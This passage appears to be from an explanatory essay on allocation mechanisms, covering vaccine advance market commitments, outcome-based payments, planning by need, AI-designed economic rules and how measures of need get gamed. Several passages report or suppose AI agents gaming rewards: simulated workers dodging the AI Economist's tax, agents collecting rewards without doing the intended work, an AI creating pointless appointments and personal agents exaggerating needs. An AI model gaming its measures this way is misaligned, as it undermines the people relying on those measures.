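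According to *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022), the promise solves what economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose a factory costs $100 million to build and can then make 100 million doses at $1 each. The company has to charge at least $2 a dose to cover its costs. But once the factory exists, a buyer can offer $1.20, and the company will accept because otherwise the factory would sit idle. A company that sees this coming won't build the factory, and the buyer won't get any vaccine. A binding promise to pay more than $2 makes both better off.

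In 2010, Fox News reported that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Pfizer would each supply 30 million doses a year for ten years, initially at $7 a dose and at $3.50 for most of the period. $1.5 billion is enough to pay the extra $3.50 on about 430 million doses. The World Health Organization set the criteria vaccines had to meet. The commitment also gave companies a reason to cover the strains that cause disease in poorer countries and to use packaging that takes up less refrigerator space.

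Gavi, the international alliance that runs the scheme, says countries had immunised more than 215 million children with its support by the end of 2019. Sixty countries had introduced the vaccine, and coverage in the countries Gavi supports had risen from 37% in 2015 to 49%, just above the world average. The capped price was less than 5% of the US public price. Gavi also put $3.3 billion of its own money into the vaccine between 2009 and 2020, so the $1.5 billion was less than a third of the cost.

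The number of lives the vaccine saved is less clear. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) estimates 700,000 within about ten years. Medical Xpress' *Expanding use of pneumococcal conjugate vaccines could save 700,000 children* (2024) reports a later model in which the vaccines save almost 700,000 children by 2030. The earlier estimate looks too high unless the two cover different countries. If it is right, donors paid roughly $6,500 per life saved.

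### Who deserves the credit

The vaccine saved those lives, and some children would have got it without the commitment. According to Doctors Without Borders' *Gavi to release funds from pneumonia vaccine subsidy* (2020), Pfizer and GSK already had vaccines close to market when the scheme began, and they received most of the money. When the companies signed, the charity had pointed out that an earlier version had been on sale since 2000.

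Gavi argues that the money persuaded companies to expand production, and that children in the poorest countries used to wait more than a decade for new vaccines. Both accounts can be true, since the commitment probably did little to get the first vaccines invented but may have done a lot to get enough of them made. In their 2022 paper, Kremer and colleagues find that the best design for such a commitment depends heavily on how far along the product is. A company with a nearly finished vaccine needs a reason to build a bigger factory, while one that has barely started needs a reason to do the research.

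Nobody can measure the commitment's effect directly, because we can't observe what would have happened without it. *Unjournal Evals*, which introduces independent reviews of the 2020 paper, notes that the paper's estimates of the scheme's value are based on rough comparisons with other vaccines, and that the paper did not go through full peer review.

The price is also disputed. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, joined in June 2020 and charged $2.00 a dose, when the lowest price from the other two had been $2.90. By then only $262 million of the $1.5 billion was left, and Gavi awarded $75 million of it to the Serum Institute. If the donors had held back more money for later entrants, the cheaper vaccine might have arrived sooner, but Pfizer and GSK might have built less capacity. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) warns that the global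 purchasing scheme for Covid vaccines drew heavily on the same model.

The scheme left some people out. A witness told Canada's parliament, according to openparliament.ca, that humanitarian organisations had no clear way to get the vaccine for people whom Gavi's distribution and ordinary health systems don't reach. The scheme rewarded companies for selling to a list of buyers, so it gave no weight to the needs of a sick child whom none of those buyers served.

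This fits the usual criticisms of missions, of which Tomašev and colleagues list five: they oversimplify complex problems, rely on orders from the top, consult too few of the people affected, favour particular companies and can do harm elsewhere. The vaccine commitment avoided the worst of these problems because its goal was narrow. A dose is easy to count, and researchers had already shown that it protects children. Few other needs are so closely tied to something a buyer can count.

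### Paying for better lives

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes paying suppliers according to how well their customers' lives go. An AI-run intermediary would represent thousands of people and negotiate contracts for them. A gym, which now profits most from members who pay every month but never come, would instead earn money when its members stayed fit. The supplier of an AI assistant would earn money when its users flourished by their own standards.

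Suppose the intermediary pays the gym 100 for every member who passes a fitness test after a year.

| | Healthy 25-year-old | 60-year-old with bad knees |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing without the gym | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of passing with the gym | 90% | 40% |
| Expected payment to the gym | 90 | 40 |
| What the gym adds | 10 points | 30 points |

The gym does three times as much good for the 60-year-old but earns less than half as much, so it will advertise to the young. The intermediary could pay only for the improvement the gym causes, but nobody can observe how a member would have done without the gym. The intermediary would have to estimate this from similar people, and the gym would then look for members who were fitter than their estimates.

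Something like this happened in a federal job training programme in the United States, which rewarded training centres partly for how many trainees had a job when they left. In 2004 the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke reported that centres chose when to record a trainee as having left to make their numbers look better. They also found that this gaming made the training less effective.

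Edelman and colleagues know that measurement is the hard part, and they list resistance to manipulation among their open questions. Their main proposal is to study people's values more carefully than purchases and clicks allow, since those also reflect addiction and social pressure. In one method they describe, a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to in a difficult decision. Participants then judge which values are wiser in that situation. In a test on how ChatGPT should answer sensitive questions, 89% of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

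That level of agreement is impressive, but nobody's income depended on the answers. If a gym's revenue depended on what its members told an interviewer, the gym would start coaching them on what to say.

Edelman and colleagues also mention the simpler option of taxing some activities more heavily. They distinguish "human-detached" activity, such as financial speculation in which one side's gain is the other's loss, from "human-antagonistic" activity, such as selling addictive products. A tax requires less information than payment for outcomes, because officials only have to sort activities into broad groups rather than score each customer's life. Most countries already tax tobacco this way.

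Speculation is harder to classify because the same contract to sell wheat next summer may be insurance for the farmer and a gamble for the fund that buys it. The tax discussed earlier, on chips sold to machines, has the same problem, and buyers would soon learn to describe their purchases in whichever way was taxed less.

### Providing things by need

A government can also provide some goods directly to whoever needs them, outside the market. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could let societies move away from prices and allocate resources according to "people's genuine needs", through universal public services. They argue that the old objection to planning, that nobody could do the calculations, might no longer apply.

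Hayek's objection, however, was mainly about information. Faster computers don't help a planner collect facts that people discover only by choosing. For example, a family will say it needs a warmer flat if asked, but it may not know how much of its food budget it would give up for one until the heating bill arrives.

Personal agents might narrow this gap, since an agent with access to someone's bills, messages and medical records could report a lot about their needs. But if reporting a greater need gets its user more, a loyal agent has a reason to exaggerate. Prices prevent this by making people pay for what they ask for. Giving everyone the same number of credits to spend does the same without favouring the rich.

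The second objection is that the planners may not stay impartial. If the state decides which medicines count as needs, their manufacturers will lobby for a place on the list. O'Neill and colleagues propose having AI set out a range of policies and letting citizens deliberate and vote on them directly. That would make a quiet deal with officials harder, but whoever controlled the AI would influence which policies citizens saw.

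These arguments are strong against planning everything but much weaker against public provision of a few essentials. Many countries already provide schooling, vaccines and emergency care publicly and leave goods such as kettles to the market. Weitzman found that equal rations do better than market prices where incomes are far apart and people's needs are alike. This supports the division, because nearly every small child needs the same vaccines, while people want very different kettles.

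O'Neill and colleagues also propose "satisficing", which means reaching a minimum level of several things instead of maximising one of them. An AI told to maximise the number of medical appointments might create huge numbers of pointless ones. It would have no reason to push any one measure to an extreme if it were told instead to make sure that everyone can see a doctor within a week and has clean water and a safe home. This is harder when there isn't enough to reach all the minimums, because somebody then has to decide which comes first.

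### Rules that AI designs

Researchers have also used AI to write the rules. In 2022 Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind had people play an investment game in which some started with more money than others. Players chose how much to put into a shared fund, which grew, and a rule divided it among them. If a player with 10 coins puts in 5 and a player with 2 coins puts in both, a rule that pays people by the number of coins they gave pays the richer player two and a half times as much as the poorer one. If the rule instead pays by the fraction of their wealth they gave, the poorer player gets twice as much as the richer one.

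Researchers trained an AI to find the payment rule that would win the most votes from players. The rule it found reduced the initial inequality, paid little to people who contributed little, and won a majority against human-designed rules. But majority voting protects unusual needs poorly, because most players can vote for a rule that neglects the rest.

The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce developed around the same time, ran entirely in simulation. AI workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, while another AI set their income tax. The tax-setting AI was meant to achieve a high product of equality and total output, and its taxes scored 16% higher on that measure than a leading economist's formula. The workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their tax.

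Later experiments have come closer to real behaviour. Seth Karten and colleagues (2025) replaced the simple workers with language models that played people of different incomes and backgrounds. Koster and colleagues returned to human players in 2025, in a game where a common pool ran out if players kept too much of what they received. Their AI learned to give generously when the pool was full and to give less for a while to players who had kept too much. The researchers then wrote a simpler, understandable rule that imitated the AI, and players preferred it.

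### When several planners do better than one

In all these experiments, a single authority sets the rule. *When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025) describes a case where a single planner fails and several competing planners succeed.

Suppose everyone in a town travels to work by self-driving car and can take either of two roads. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it, 30 if half do, and so on. If people choose for themselves, they all take the short road, because it is never slower, and the trip takes everyone 60 minutes. Splitting the cars evenly would be best, with an average trip of 45 minutes. A planner could do this fairly by having the cars take turns. But a passenger whose turn it is to take the long road can override the car and get to work in 30 minutes.

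The planners therefore need a credible threat. Geffner and colleagues rule out punishments that hurt everyone, including the planner that carries them out. Each planner can still threaten to stop cooperating and choose the routes that are fastest for its own passengers. The harm to a disobedient passenger depends on the number of planners. With $n$ planners of equal size, selfish planning puts $n/(n+1)$ of the cars on the short road.

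| Planners of equal size | Cars on the short road | Time for someone who always takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 67% | 40 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 48 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes |

A single planner carries everybody, so it has no reason to crowd the short road, and a disobedient passenger always completes the trip in 30 minutes. With four planners, the same passenger's trip would take 48 minutes, longer than the 45 minutes it takes under cooperation. Under the strategy Geffner and colleagues propose, four planners would respond to disobedience by routing selfishly for 12 days and then go back to taking turns.

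In general, the best outcome is achievable if no planner controls as much as a quarter of the cars. It is not achievable if there are only one or two planners, or if one controls more than half the cars. This is nearly the reverse of what happened with pricing agents, where cooperation between sellers cost customers money and was harder to sustain with more competitors.

Tomašev and colleagues cite this result as a reason to consider decentralised markets. The reason is weak because Geffner and colleagues have proved the result only for this pair of roads and conjecture that something similar holds elsewhere. The single planner also has unusually little power. A city would get an even split without any planners by charging a toll worth 30 minutes of people's time.

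However, the toll would give the short road to whoever could best afford it, and taking turns ignores who is in a hurry. If everyone had the same number of driving credits, a parent could spend more of them on the morning a child was ill and take the long road the next day. Tomašev and colleagues mention early work (Elokda and colleagues, 2024) in which auctions of this kind went well as long as the agents could foresee how much they would lose by giving way.

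### Every measure of need can be gamed

Donated livers are a good test of allocation by need, because they are scarce and the law forbids selling them. Until 2002, American rules gave priority to patients in intensive care. The economist Jason Snyder found that transplant centres put fewer of their patients in intensive care after that rule ended, apparently because they had been putting some there to move them up the list. The drop was larger where several centres competed for the same livers.

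The new rules relied on a formula that uses blood tests to predict how likely a patient is to die within three months. The formula is much harder to manipulate, but in 2012 investigators in Germany, which used the same formula, discovered that doctors had falsified records, for example by reporting dialysis that never took place.

The doctors were risking their careers, and each could falsify only a few records. An agent that earns money from a score can try thousands of ways to raise it, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may collect rewards without doing what the rewards were for. The most robust measures are ones the claimant can't influence, such as the number of poor people in a food bank's area. But these measures are crude, since a poor family in a rich district counts for little. An authority could instead let agents report needs in detail and have people check a random sample,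 with penalties large enough to make lying unprofitable.

Even when data are reported honestly, someone has to choose what to measure. The American formula favours the patient who will die soonest. The formula Britain adopted in 2018 for most adult patients estimates how much longer each would live over the next five years with the transplant than without it. Because the count stops after five years, a 25-year-old gets no credit for the decades that might follow. A ten-year count would rank some of the same patients differently, and medical tests cannot determine which count is right.
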